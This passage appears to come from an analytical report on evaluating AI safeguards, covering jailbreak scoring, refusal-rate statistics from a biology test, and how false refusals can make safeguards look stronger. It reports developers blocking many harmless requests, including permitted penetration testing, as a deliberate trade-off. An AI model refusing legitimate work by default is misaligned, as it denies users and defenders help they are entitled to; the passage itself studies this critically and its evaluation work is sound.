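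A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix this week. To follow a trend, testers could also score each jailbreak's capability gain against the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. In the example above, that score would still be 3 in 2028.

### Robustness and false refusals

A developer can also make its safeguards look stronger by blocking more legitimate requests. This makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's statement that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests a day, 80 of them malicious, and the new ones block 1,000. If 800 of those are malicious, the new safeguards block ten times as many malicious requests, and the share blocked by mistake stays at 20%. If only 200 are malicious, they block two and a half times as many, and the number of legitimate requests blocked rises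 from 20 to 800. OpenAI could describe either result as blocking ten times more potentially harmful activity. It acknowledges that the measures can inconvenience legitimate users and lets them retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

SecureBio reported how often Sol's biology safeguards let it answer high-risk prompts and how often they made it refuse safe ones. Its BioTIER test contains safe, high-risk and dual-use prompts, the last being those whose answers could serve honest or harmful purposes. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones. Sol's biology safeguards therefore seem too lenient rather than too strict. GPT-6 Astra's later refusal rate of 82.9% is clear progress only if Astra still answers nearly all the safe prompts.

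The 99% figure can't supply what's missing from OpenAI's cyber claim, because it covers a different subject. It also excludes the dual-use prompts, where false refusals are most likely and hardest to define.

Anthropic says it accepts more false refusals in exchange for security. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", so they block many harmless cyber requests that don't look clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For now, it also expects to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, because it can't reliably tell who is asking.

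False refusals can increase misuse risk, because defenders who can't get help finding flaws will fix fewer of them before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model. To limit this damage, Anthropic aims to block only the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It argues that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly reports a flaw.

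Fortress measures false refusals but ranks models by risk alone, so a model that refuses many harmless requests can still rank first. It would be fairer to adjust each system until it wrongly refuses the same share of a common set of harmless requests, such as 0.1%, and then attack it. Outsiders usually can't change a commercial system's thresholds, but they can run the same harmless requests on every release. If the attack success rate halves while false refusals stay the same, the safeguards have improved, but if false refusals have tripled, the developer may only have made the same classifier stricter.
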